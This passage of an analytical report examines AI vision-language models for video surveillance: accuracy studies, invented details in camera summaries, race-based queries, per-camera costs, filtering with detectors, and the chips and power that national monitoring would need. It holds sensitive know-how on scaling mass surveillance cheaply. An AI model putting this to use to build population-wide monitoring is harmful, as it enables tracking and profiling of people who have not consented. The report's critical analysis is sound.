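Cavasin and colleagues prefer Qwen2.5-VL, and report that it flagged potentially relevant activity in over 66% of the videos and cut review time by more than 85%. Both figures are weaker than they sound, because every video contained the event the model was asked to find. It found nothing in about a third of them, and when it answered "yes" it may have picked the wrong moment. It flagged 87% of the robbery and fighting videos, but only 33% of those showing abuse and 23% of those showing shootings.

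The 85% figure comes from comparing the model's running time with the length of the video. Qwen2.5-VL took about 0.145 seconds per frame, with one frame for each second of video, so it finished in about 15% of the playing time. The researchers didn't time any officers, who would still have to look at the flagged frames and might have to search the rest for what the model missed.

InstructBLIP detected nearly every event because it answered "yes" for nearly every frame, including 82% of those that did not show the event. The researchers combined coverage, speed and restraint into one score that ranks the models without hand-labelled frames. The ranking agreed with the hand-checked false-alarm rates, which is mildly encouraging, but it covered only four models. The score also rewards a "yes" anywhere in a video, even in ordinary videos, where every "yes" is a mistake.

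Even the most cautious model, Qwen2.5-VL, would raise too many false alarms for continuous monitoring. It flagged about 7 in 10,000 frames of the ordinary videos for each question. A camera that sends one frame per second produces 86,400 a day, so at that rate each question would produce about 60 false "yes" answers a day, and all 13 questions nearly 800. Many would fall close together and count as one alarm, but a few hundred cameras would still produce more alarms than a control room could handle.

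The results depended heavily on how the question was worded. When it asked whether something "could be interpreted as" the event, LLaVA answered "uncertain" for 80% of the hand-checked frames and so caught only 17% of the event frames. Other failures came from obstructed views, events outside the picture and frozen video. Because the software analyzed each frame separately, it could not distinguish a man reaching for his wallet from one putting back something he had thought of stealing.

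### Other tests, and newer models

Benschop and colleagues, from Delft University of Technology and a Dutch police laboratory, tested four small models on short stretches of video. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL, received only single frames in the VESSI test. The models distinguished fights from normal activity fairly well, with 82% to 86% correct, but they wrongly reported fights in 8.5% to 24.5% of the normal clips. On UCF-Crime, where they chose among 13 types of event and "normal", they got between 13% and 45% right, depending on the model and the instructions, compared with about 7% for random guessing. The scoring was generous, since it counted a video as correct if any segment of it received the right label.

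Showing the models a few example pictures raised the accuracy of one model, NVILA, from 27% to 45%, but it made Gemma 3 slightly less accurate and raised its false-alarm rate from 22% to 69%. When the researchers blurred people's faces, as an operator might to protect privacy, accuracy at spotting fights fell by 2 to 5 percentage points and false alarms rose by 2 to 10.5 points. That is a modest loss for hiding faces, although people who already get too many false alarms might not accept it.

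The models in both studies were small and are now old. *VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including larger and newer ones, mostly on footage from fixed cameras in warehouses, streets and public places. NVIDIA, which sells products for this market, ran the study with Clemson University. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82 out of 100 at checking whether a stated event had happened, and the weakest model scored 28. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 78% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the best current models would probably score at least as high.

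The best models still had trouble identifying when events happened. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average overlap between its answer and the true interval, at 55.7%. When models had to list events with times, they often described the events correctly but got the times wrong. Part of the difficulty is that surveillance video has long quiet stretches with a brief event somewhere in them. With the same instructions and measure, the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B scored 61.2% on clips of people doing scripted household activities and 46.8% on footage from fixed cameras.

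A wrong time matters less in a search if the video still exists, because an officer can watch the minutes before and after it. If the video has been deleted and only the log remains, a wrong time could place someone at a scene before or after they were there.

Scores also fell where people behaved less predictably. NVIDIA's own Cosmos3-Super answered 76% of the questions about warehouses correctly but only 55% of those about "smart spaces", where human activity is least structured. The researchers have no human scores yet, so it is hard to say how large the gap would be for people.

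### Invented details, "suspicious" people and race

Vision-language models sometimes describe things that aren't there. Android Authority reported complaints about Google's Home Brief, a daily written summary of what home cameras have recorded. One user's summary mentioned people at home on a day when the house was empty. Another user's camera described cats as raccoons, and a third user's camera described a dog across the street as a person on the porch. These anecdotes don't establish an error rate. False entries in a log look the same as true ones, so a search for "person on the porch" would return both.

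Vague queries cause a different problem. Unlike "violin case", the word "suspicious" names no visible feature, so the model's interpretation depends on what its training texts associate with the word. Stanley's examples of instructions that operators can now type include "if someone is behaving suspiciously". The operator receives an alert without knowing what standard produced it, and a change of wording or model could change that standard. In a July 2025 post, the ACLU objected to the plate-reader company Flock using AI to report drivers to police when the AI classified their movements as suspicious.

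Stanley's most troubling example is "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood". A conventional system could do this only if its makers had built in a category for race. A vision-language model will handle the request like any other description unless its provider or the surrounding software blocks it. Even without such an alert, a log that mentions skin colour creates the same problem, because anyone with access can later search by it.

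Banning certain search words would not be a simple remedy, because witnesses often mention race when they describe a suspect. The NYPD's camera policy forbids police action based on a person's race, but it doesn't stop anyone from running a search that mentions race. The licence for VANTAGE-Bench prohibits biometric identification and demographic profiling, but it covers only the test material, not the models. Neither Cavasin and colleagues nor Benschop and colleagues compared errors between racial groups, so their results can't show whether these models share the bias found in face recognition.

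Stanley worries about the technology whether it works or fails. The surveillance research firm IPVM tested one company's new product and found some results "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad". Stanley fears that such tools will become just reliable enough for people to stop checking them, which could lead to false accusations. VESSI keeps the frame behind each alert, which lets officers check the alert, but they still have to do so.

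If the tools become accurate, they will collect more information about people, and employers, shops and police will be able to judge people in more situations. For example, a search that reliably finds a suspect with a violin case will also find every violinist in the city. Stanley expects that machines could then enforce almost any rule that someone could enforce by watching people. Better models reduce the danger of false accusations but increase the danger of this kind of monitoring, so a city can't decide whether to use them from accuracy scores alone.

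## What it costs to analyse a camera's video

An operator who runs a vision-language model on camera footage pays mainly for tokens. Four numbers determine the bill:

annual cost = cameras × frames per year × tokens per frame × price per token

The formula covers only the images sent to the model. The model's text output, the network connection, the disks and the computers that prepare the video cost extra.

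### An estimate for every camera in America

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) applied this arithmetic to the whole United States. Patel assumed 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of $0.10 per million tokens. The price came from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run.

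Sampling a camera's video every ten seconds produces about 3.15 million frames a year. At 1,000 tokens per frame, that is 3.15 billion tokens, which cost about $315, or 3.6 cents an hour. For 100 million cameras, the total is $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

A guard paid the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour to watch one camera would cost 200 times as much as AI analysis of its video. If the guard watched ten cameras at once, the cost per camera would still be 20 times as high. Few guards earn so little, so the actual ratios would usually be higher.

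In 2025, Stanley put the cost of analysing video with Google's Gemini models at roughly 10 cents an hour. The price list in Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* helps explain the difference. Gemini 2.0 uses 258 tokens per frame, at one frame per second, or about 929,000 tokens an hour. At $0.10 per million tokens, an hour of video costs 9.3 cents. This setting covers ten times as many frames as Patel's, with about a quarter of the tokens for each.

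Stanley also cites the technologist Simon Willison, who calculated in December 2024 that a Gemini model could analyse 68,000 photos for $1.68. A camera sampled every ten seconds produces that many pictures in eight days, so analysing a year of them would cost about $78 at Willison's rate. Stanley's rate comes to about $880 a year.

Few buyers have close to 100 million cameras. At Patel's rate, the French railway SNCF would pay about $22 million a year for its 70,000 cameras, and a shop with ten cameras would pay $3,150.

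### Changing the assumptions

The table keeps Patel's price of $0.10 per million tokens and varies the other two settings. It shows the cost of analysing one camera's video for a year, without any written output.

| Sampling | 70 tokens per frame | 280 tokens per frame | 1,000 tokens per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame a minute | $4 | $15 | $53 |
| One frame every ten seconds | $22 | $88 | $315 |
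| One frame a second | $221 | $883 | $3,154 |

*Frame rate.* Patel's rate of one frame every ten seconds would produce a reasonable record of who and what was on a street, but it would miss many of the brief events that police care about. A pedestrian covers about 14 metres in ten seconds, which is enough to cross a narrow view without appearing in any frame, and a bag can change hands in one or two seconds. The VESSI experiment sampled one frame a second, which would cost ten times as much.

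Patel's 1,000 tokens per frame is close to what Gemini uses for a detailed still image. According to Google's *Media resolution*, the Gemini 3 and 4 models use 1,120 tokens for a still image by default, but only 70 for a frame of video, or 280 at the high setting. Google considers 70 enough to recognise and describe most actions, and recommends 280 for dense text or small details. Small details often matter in street footage, because a person at the far end of a road may be only a few dozen pixels tall.

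Patel gives no source for his figure of 100 million cameras. The 2014 study that Stanley cited in 2019 implied about 40 million, and an industry estimate for 2018 was 70 million. If owners kept adding cameras at that pace, the total would have passed 100 million in 2022 and reached about 130 million in 2026. This is a rough check because the two estimates may have used different methods, but it makes 100 million plausible and perhaps low. The cost is proportional to the number of cameras, rising from $22 billion for 70 million to $41 billion for 130 million. These totals assume that one buyer could get the video from every camera, though other people own most of them.

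*Written output.* Patel's calculation leaves out output tokens, which cost several times as much as input tokens. The 40-word descriptions in the Delft experiments come to about 60 tokens each. The next table adds one of these descriptions per frame to Patel's 1,000 input tokens every ten seconds. Prices for the two open-weight Gemma models come from the price tracker LMMarketCap, and the others from Google Cloud.

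| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Pictures | Words | Total per camera-year | 100 million cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | $0.04 / $0.08 | $126 | $15 | $141 | $14 billion |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10 / $0.40 | $315 | $76 | $391 | $39 billion |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.12 / $0.37 | $378 | $70 | $448 | $45 billion |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 / $1.50 | $788 | $284 | $1,072 | $107 billion |
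| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 / $2.50 | $946 | $473 | $1,419 | $142 billion |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, from January 2027 | $1.50 / $7.50 | $4,730 | $1,419 | $6,150 | $615 billion |

The cost varies more than fortyfold depending on the model. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82 out of 100 at checking events in VANTAGE-Bench, and it costs about 16 times as much as a model at Patel's price. The cheapest model in the table may not be good value, because a model from the same Gemma 3 family raised many false alarms about fights in the Delft tests.

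The model's written output makes up more of the bill as the pictures get cheaper. With 70-token frames, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would cost $66 a year for the pictures and still $473 for the words. An operator could cut the cost of the words to $79 by asking for one description a minute. Models that reason before answering cost more, since Google charges for that reasoning as output. Google charges half price for batch jobs, which suit a log that nobody needs until the next day.

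### Costs outside the formula

A camera that sends video at a moderate 2 megabits per second produces about 7.9 terabytes a year. At five cents a gigabyte, the disks to keep all of it would cost $394, which is more than Patel's figure for analysing it. Operators who reuse their disks each month avoid most of that cost.

The cost of the connection is harder to estimate because it depends on the site. A camera on a building's existing network may add almost nothing, while one on a mobile connection has to send 7.9 terabytes a year over it. The operator can avoid most of this traffic by sending only the frames that the model will analyse. One 100-kilobyte frame every ten seconds adds up to 315 gigabytes a year, or 4% of the video.

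Decoding the video takes computing too. The compressed stream typically contains a complete picture every few seconds, so a system that needs one frame every ten seconds can decode only some of those pictures. Software that checks every frame for movement has to decode the whole stream.

People's time can easily cost more than any of this. Spending one minute a day checking each camera's alerts, at $7.25 an hour, adds $44 per camera per year.

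### Do prices fall tenfold a year?

Patel expected the cost to fall quickly. If a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper each year, the $30 billion falls to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. Patel wrote that by 2030 it might cost the government less to understand what was happening everywhere in the country than to remodel the White House.

Some price studies support a rate like that. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running a model to reach a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, but cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

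The price of analysing camera video may not fall at the average rate. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. If describing a street scene is an easy task that cheap models already do about as well as a buyer needs, its price may fall slowly. The poor results on timing suggest that it may be a harder task, in which case its price could fall faster. Neither study measured prices for video, so they don't show how fast those prices fall.

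Prices for cheap models as a group have fallen more slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price of models below $0.50 per million input tokens halved about every 1.1 years, falling 1.9-fold a year. The trend fits the data loosely. Du also groups models by price, so a model that drops from $1 to $0.30 joins the cheap group and its fall isn't counted there. Du's result describes the price of cheap models, whereas Patel's claim is about the cost of a fixed ability.

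The projected bill for national monitoring in 2030 depends heavily on how fast costs fall. Starting from $31.5 billion in March 2026, it would drop to about $3 million if costs fell tenfold a year, $50 million at fivefold, $2.5 billion at 1.9-fold and $3.8 billion at 1.7-fold. Even at the slowest rate, a large government could afford national monitoring, but a city or small agency could not.

Google's cheapest models have become more expensive per token. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite costs $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs $0.30 and $2.50. The newer models use fewer tokens for each video frame, so the cost of a second of video, at one frame a second, has risen only slightly, from $0.0000194 to $0.0000210. The newer models are also better, so the price of a given level of ability may still have fallen, but a buyer who switches to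 each new version doesn't pay less.

Open-weight prices have followed a similar pattern so far. LMMarketCap lists Gemma 4 31B at $0.12, about what Patel assumed in March. A tenfold annual fall would have brought the price of an equally good model down to about $0.02 by December. But Gemma 4 may be better than the models Patel had in mind, and the cheapest of the 318 models in Du's March 2026 data was priced at $0.01.

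Token prices can also drop suddenly. OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, Fortune (2026) reported in September, and customers were also moving to cheaper models. But *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose during 2026 while token prices fell. An agency that rents GPUs to run an open-weight model itself may therefore have missed out on the savings. If rents keep rising, sellers of tokens will also find it harder to keep cutting prices.

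### Sending fewer frames to the large model

Operators can cut costs without waiting for token prices to fall, because most surveillance footage shows an unchanging scene, such as an empty corridor or car park. Describing that scene every ten seconds produces the same sentence thousands of times.

The simplest remedy is a motion filter. The software compares each frame with the one before and discards it if few pixels have changed. This takes very little computing, but the filter doesn't identify what moved. Rain, headlights and branches trigger it, as they triggered some of the detectors in the French trial, and it discards frames that show a person lying still.

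A small object detector is a better filter because it looks specifically for people and vehicles. Al-Hamadani (2025), in *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?*, compared the costs and accuracy of the YOLO detector with those of two vision-language models. On 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes, YOLO found and correctly labelled 91.2% of objects, against 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 71.3% for GPT-4. For objects less than 32 pixels across, YOLO scored 76.3% and Gemini 41.8%, so the detector's advantage is larger for the distant figures that street cameras often record. But on 500 photographs of products YOLO had not been trained to recognise, it found none, while Gemini found 52.3%.

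The detector's main cost comes at the start. To train it to recognise 100 kinds of object, Al-Hamadani assumed 100 pictures of each kind, with three objects to mark in every picture. Marking costs $0.30 per object, plus 20% for checking and fees, which comes to $10,800. Training and a $500 device to run the detector bring the total to $11,616. After that, each image costs about $0.00004, compared with $0.00025 for Gemini, so the detector becomes cheaper overall after about 55 million images.

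Al-Hamadani concluded that most businesses would never reach 55 million images and should use the vision-language model, but camera networks reach that number quickly. At one frame every ten seconds, 18 cameras produce that many images in a year, and SNCF's 70,000 cameras would take a little over two hours. At Patel's price of $0.0001 per frame instead of $0.00025, the break-even point rises to about 194 million images, which 62 cameras produce in a year. A filter that looks only for people and vehicles needs even fewer images to break even, because ready-made detectors already recognise both.

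These figures are rough because the study has a single author and some of its numbers are inconsistent. One cost table implies about $0.00035 per image for YOLO, nearly nine times the figure in the text, and at that price the detector would never break even. The lower figure is more plausible for a busy system, since YOLO took only 9 milliseconds per image on a datacenter GPU.

### Choosing a model size for each moment

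Larger detectors cost more to run, but a small one works well for a quiet scene in good light. Sela, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) note in *RedunCut* that analysing a single stream at 30 frames a second can cost over $1,000 a month. They estimate that a system that always chose the smallest adequate detector could cut costs by up to tenfold compared with using one size throughout.

The difficulty is that nobody has marked the correct answers in live video, so the system has to guess how accurate each model will be. RedunCut does this for short segments of about two seconds:

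1. It runs one model on a few frames and records signs of difficulty, such as how many objects the model seems to see.
2. It looks up similar past segments to estimate whether trying another size would save more than the trial costs.
3. When no further trial looks worthwhile, it predicts each model's accuracy from the past segments and runs the best choice on the whole segment.

In the researchers' example, a small model costs 30 units per segment, a medium one 55 and a large one 100. The system must have a 90% chance of meeting its accuracy target. The medium model meets the target on only 70% of past segments, so without a trial the system has to use the large one, for 100 units. Trying the large model on a few frames first costs 10 units. After the trial, the system can use the small model in 20% of cases and the medium one in 50%, but needs the large one in the other 30%. The expected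 cost is then 0.2 × 30 + 0.5 × 55 + 0.3 × 100 = 63.5 units, or 73.5 including the trial.

On video from fixed surveillance cameras, RedunCut needed 42% to 76% less computing than an earlier method that also switched between model sizes, at the same accuracy. It needed 38% to 61% less than another method, which uses a small neural network to pick the size. Across surveillance, road and drone video, the paper's summary reports savings of 14% to 62%. The surveillance test used only eight videos of up to five minutes, and its "correct" answers came from a large model. The researchers measured computing by counting arithmetic operations, which is only a rough guide to the bill. They tested conventional detectors and trackers, so the percentages may not carry over to vision-language models, although an operator could switch between a cheap and an expensive one in the same way.

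### Analysing video only when someone asks

An agency can also leave the footage unanalysed until it has a question. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a Google feature that works this way on uploaded files. The model skims a video, then loads the parts that seem relevant to the question, at whatever speed it needs. This used up to 88% fewer tokens and cost up to 66% less than reading the video at one frame a second.

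These are best cases. The trade publication PPC Land pointed out that the test with the largest token saving had the smallest gain in accuracy, and that operators who already sample less than one frame a second would save less. It reported a cost of close to $0.10 per question, with about 90% accuracy, on a test using videos about an hour long.

Describing an hour of footage in advance with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite costs about 4.5 cents at Patel's settings. Waiting to analyse footage until investigators ask about it is therefore cheaper, unless they ask about nearly half of all the footage they record. A detective who wants to know about one street on one evening would do best to wait. An agency that wants to search a whole city for any person at any time would pay less if it described all its footage in advance. It would also need those descriptions if it planned to delete the video.

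### In the camera or in the datacenter

Edge processing means analysing video in or near the camera. Al-Hamadani's $500 device costs $167 a year if it is used for three years. Giving each of 100 million cameras its own device would cost $50 billion up front, but sharing each device among ten cameras would cut the cost to $17 per camera per year. Stanley reports that most commercial surveillance cameras already have some form of video analytics built in, so many operators may not need to buy a device.

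Edge processing reduces the cost of the connection, since the camera can send a few selected frames or a line of text instead of the video. But the chips are small and sit idle whenever the street is empty. An accelerator in a datacenter can process another camera's video during that time, and it can run much larger models. Stanley expects vision-language models will increasingly run locally too. For now, an obvious compromise is to run the detector near the camera and the large model in a datacenter.

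### One street camera with a filter

Suppose ten cameras share a device that runs a detector on one frame a second from each. Ten images a second is a small load for a detector that can process about 110 a second on a datacenter GPU. People or vehicles are in view 20% of the time, and while they are, the system sends a frame to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite every ten seconds. Alternatively, a tracker follows each person or vehicle, and the system sends one frame for each of the 500 new arrivals a day.

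| Frames sent to the large model | Descriptions per year | Large model | Detector | Total per camera-year | 100 million cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every ten seconds | 3,154,000 | $391 | none | $391 | $39 billion |
| Every ten seconds with someone or something in view | 631,000 | $78 | $17 | $95 | $9.5 billion |
| One for each new person or vehicle | 182,500 | $23 | $17 | $39 | $3.9 billion |

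The filter cuts the cost by three-quarters, and the tracker cuts it by nine-tenths, to less than half a cent an hour. Cheaper tokens help much less after that. A tenfold fall in token prices would reduce the total with the tracker only from $39 to $19, because the detector's hardware would still cost $17.

If the detector wrongly rejects a frame, the large model never sees it and can't correct the mistake. The system would also miss a fire or an abandoned bag in an empty corridor, unless the detector covered those too.

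How much the filter saves depends on the scene. In a busy station, where somebody is in view 95% of the time, it would save less than 1%. Describing each passer-by once in a station passage used by 20,000 people a day would cost about $900 a year, more than twice the price of describing a frame every ten seconds whether or not anyone is in view. Filtering saves most on quiet streets and in empty car parks, where paying a guard to watch would never have been worthwhile.

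## How much datacenter capacity national monitoring would need

Patel's estimate of about $30 billion a year is the price of buying tokens from companies that already own the chips. The same workload also shows how many chips they would need. If 100 million cameras each send one frame every ten seconds, 10 million frames arrive every second. At 1,000 tokens a frame, a model has to read 10 billion tokens a second. Two more steps give the hardware and the electricity:

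chips = tokens per second ÷ tokens per second that one chip can read

power = chips × power per chip

Epoch AI publishes good estimates of power per chip. A chip's speed is much harder to estimate, because it depends on the model and on how many pictures the chip processes at once.

### How fast one chip reads pictures

*SERVAL* (2025), a paper on searching images of documents, timed several vision-language models on one Nvidia H100, a datacenter GPU. A model with 7 billion parameters took 0.29 seconds to describe a page. At that speed, describing 10 million video frames a second would take 2.9 million H100s. A model with 72 billion parameters took 1.61 seconds, which would raise the number to 16 million.

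Those timings probably overstate the computing power needed. An operator with a long queue of frames would process many at once on each chip. Each frame would take longer, but the chip would finish more frames per second. *SERVAL* did not need to do this because its system describes each document only once and can do so in advance.

The software company Red Hat tuned a system for volume, and in a standard industry test its eight Nvidia B200 chips, a newer model, sorted 79 product listings a second, or about 10 per chip. Each listing had a photograph and text. At that speed, the national workload would need about a million B200s. But Red Hat's AI model was large, with 235 billion parameters, of which it used about 22 billion for each token. A model with 7 billion parameters does roughly a third of the arithmetic per token, so a small model could plausibly process 20 frames a second, or 20,000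 tokens, on a B200. That would cut the requirement to 500,000 chips. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a larger model and because Red Hat's pictures varied widely in size.

Token prices offer a rough check. The datacenter described below cost about $81,000 per chip, including the building and power equipment. If a chip lasts four years, a company selling tokens at $0.10 per million must process about 6,500 tokens a second on each chip, continuously, to recover that cost before paying for electricity. Companies sell at that price, so they presumably reach roughly that speed, although some may use cheaper chips, earn more from output tokens or sell at a loss.

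### From chips to megawatts

The Colossus 2 datacenter in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates its size from satellite and drone images, cooling equipment and company filings. The datacenter holds about 440,000 Nvidia B200 and B300 chips and can supply them with 946 megawatts. That is about 2.15 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the power for the rest of the server.

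Sites with different chips are usually compared in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100. Each chip in Colossus 2 is about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and the whole site is 1.1 million. The measure leaves out memory and software, which also affect how fast a model runs, so the conversions below are approximate.

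The table assumes every workload runs on the type of chips used in Colossus 2. The slow case scales the 0.29 seconds from *SERVAL* to these newer chips, which gives about 9 frames a second. The fast case assumes 20 frames a second. The two filtered workloads are the ones priced earlier, in which a detector near the camera selects what to send to the large model.

| Frames sent to the large model | Frames per second, nationally | Chips, slow case | Chips, fast case | Power for the servers | Size relative to Colossus 2 |
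|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every ten seconds | 10 million | 1,150,000 | 500,000 | 1,080 to 2,470 MW | 1.1 to 2.6 times |
| Every ten seconds with someone or something in view | 2 million | 230,000 | 100,000 | 215 to 490 MW | 23% to 52% |
| One for each new person or vehicle | 580,000 | 66,000 | 29,000 | 62 to 143 MW | 7% to 15% |

Cooling and other losses add to the power the servers use. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that a whole site needs 1.2 times its servers' peak power if a company like Google or Amazon runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. At those ratios, the fast, unfiltered case would need 1.3 to 1.5 gigawatts in all. The city of San Diego uses about 0.8 gigawatts on average.

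Using Gemini's 70 tokens per frame would lower the formula's estimate for the unfiltered workload to 35,000 chips. The actual reduction would be smaller, because the model still has to process all the pixels before compressing them into 70 tokens.

Monitoring what each person is doing would raise these requirements much further, so a government could afford it only long after it could afford to know roughly who was on every street. The setup in NVIDIA's *Video Summarization Performance* processes 20 frames, or 9,000 tokens, from every ten seconds of video, which might be enough to detect a bag changing hands. For 100 million cameras, that would take 4.5 million chips even in the fast case, and about ten sites the size of Colossus 2.

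### The filter needs computing too

The filtered rows leave out the detectors, which have to process every frame to reject most of them. If each camera sent one frame a second to a datacenter, and a GPU took 9 milliseconds per frame, as in Al-Hamadani's test of YOLO, the country would need about 900,000 GPUs for the detectors alone. That is more than the fast case needs to run the large model on every tenth frame with no filter. Processing frames in batches would help, but running the detectors in or near the cameras would save much more datacenter capacity.

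In NVIDIA's *Performance Benchmarks*, one workstation-class GPU handled nine live video streams when it ran a detector and had an 8-billion-parameter model check each alert. With written captions, it handled seven. At nine streams per GPU, a hundred million cameras would need about 11 million GPUs. The test video was unusually demanding because something happened every second, but the detector would also run continuously on a quiet street.

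Running the detectors near the cameras spreads the electricity load without removing it. Ten million small devices, each serving ten cameras and drawing perhaps 20 watts, would use 200 megawatts, more than the datacenter chips in the last row of the table. But they would plug into ordinary sockets in shops and stations, so they wouldn't need a new power station nearby.

### The largest sites and national totals

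In November 2026, the largest AI datacenter by power that Epoch AI tracked was one that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 was second, and a site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses was third at 824 megawatts. These figures are estimates, and about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Any of the three datacenters could handle a large part of the unfiltered American workload in the fast case, but none could handle all of it in the slow case.

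According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest datacenter site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. The fast, unfiltered case would use about a third of that capacity.

China's sites are much smaller. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest in the country, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate the site's power, then used sales figures to work out which Huawei chips probably filled it. Huawei's chips also need more electricity for the same work. By the figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the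 site uses about two and a half times as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2.

Horinger could still describe a frame every ten seconds from each of 3 million to 6 million cameras. If detectors near the cameras sent it only one frame for each new person or vehicle, it could serve 48 million to 111 million cameras. Horinger could therefore come close to covering 100 million cameras with 7% of the leader's capacity, provided that the detectors worked and the video reached it.

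Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts worldwide AI chip sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Since 2022, 72% of the computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. On those figures, the unfiltered workload would take about 12% of the American stock in the fast case and 27% in the slow one. The most heavily filtered version would take 1% or 2%. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so all these shares are shrinking.

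Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Processing a frame every ten seconds from each of 100 million cameras, without filtering, would use between 60% and more than 100% of that total. The most heavily filtered version would use 4% to 8%.

Chips are a tighter limit in China than buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Dylan Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of datacenters of all kinds in China, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2026. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year. Huawei has also postponed selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can make, according to *Huawei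 shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

### Claims that companies build datacenters for surveillance

Some opponents of datacenters say the real reason for building them is surveillance. In *Are AI and its Massive Data Centers the Answer*, an opinion article in the right-wing magazine *The New American*, DeWeese (2026) argues that their purpose is to gather data on every American.

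People who make this argument can point to Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, who told financial analysts in September 2024 that AI would monitor police body camera video and report problems, and that constant recording would keep citizens "on their best behavior." Oracle is also a large builder of AI datacenters, and Epoch AI lists it as the owner of the chips at Abilene.

Both of those facts are on record, but they don't show that Oracle built Abilene to watch people. Ellison was forecasting, with approval, what customers would do with the technology. OpenAI uses the site, and it needs a great deal of computing to serve around a billion people. The sizes of the sites also count against DeWeese's explanation, because if one or two large ones could read a frame every ten seconds from every camera in America, camera surveillance can't account for dozens of them. DeWeese is concerned with all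 kinds of personal data, and calls, messages and payments would add to the load, but text takes far fewer tokens than video.

However, outsiders can't rule out surveillance as one of the uses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, across 86 sites. At those sites, satellite images can show how many cooling fans are turning, and filings may name the company that rents the chips, but neither shows what that company's customers are doing with the chips.

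Dwarkesh Patel makes a more defensible argument, that AI makes mass surveillance easier whatever its builders intend. If one company refuses to help a government, the government can turn to another or run an open-weight model itself. Patel expects open-weight models to be good enough by 2028 to take notes on a camera feed.

### Chips that can do either job

The argument depends on hardware being easy to switch between tasks. A GPU can answer a student's question and describe a street corner a second later. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Epoch AI estimates the company's total at 1.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year. That total would have covered the unfiltered American workload in the fast case, with some left over.

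A government could rent an entire datacenter. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI datacenter in Memphis with 276,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). A government would probably have to rent, because five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Some governments have already used commercial clouds for surveillance.

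Using idle chips would make the work cheaper still. Owning a chip at Colossus 2 costs about $2.30 an hour when spread over four years, whether or not anyone uses it. Running it adds about 24 cents an hour in electricity, including cooling, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If demand from ordinary customers falls at night, the owner can profitably sell the idle hours for a small fraction of the daytime price. Surveillance logs can be made during those hours, though they would then be of no use for live alerts. Describing one frame for each new person or vehicle in six hours a night would take about 116,000 chips in the fast case, or a quarter of Colossus 2.

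But there may be few idle hours to sell. The American think tank CNAS (2026) reported in May that AI chip production had become a binding limit on new capacity, and that demand was growing faster than many manufacturers had forecast. IFP, another think tank, notes that the big American cloud companies say they lack the AI computing power to meet demand. An agency that wants half a million chips has to outbid banks, software companies and AI developers. A rich government could do that, or could pass a law that gave it priority, while a city would have to pay the market price.

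The filtered workload needs so little capacity that competition for chips would hardly obstruct it and new datacenters hardly make it more feasible, which weakens both sides of this dispute. Blocking one project would leave millions of suitable chips at other sites, including abroad. New datacenters matter more for monitoring that needs more computing, such as processing two frames a second from every camera, and for the price of all monitoring.

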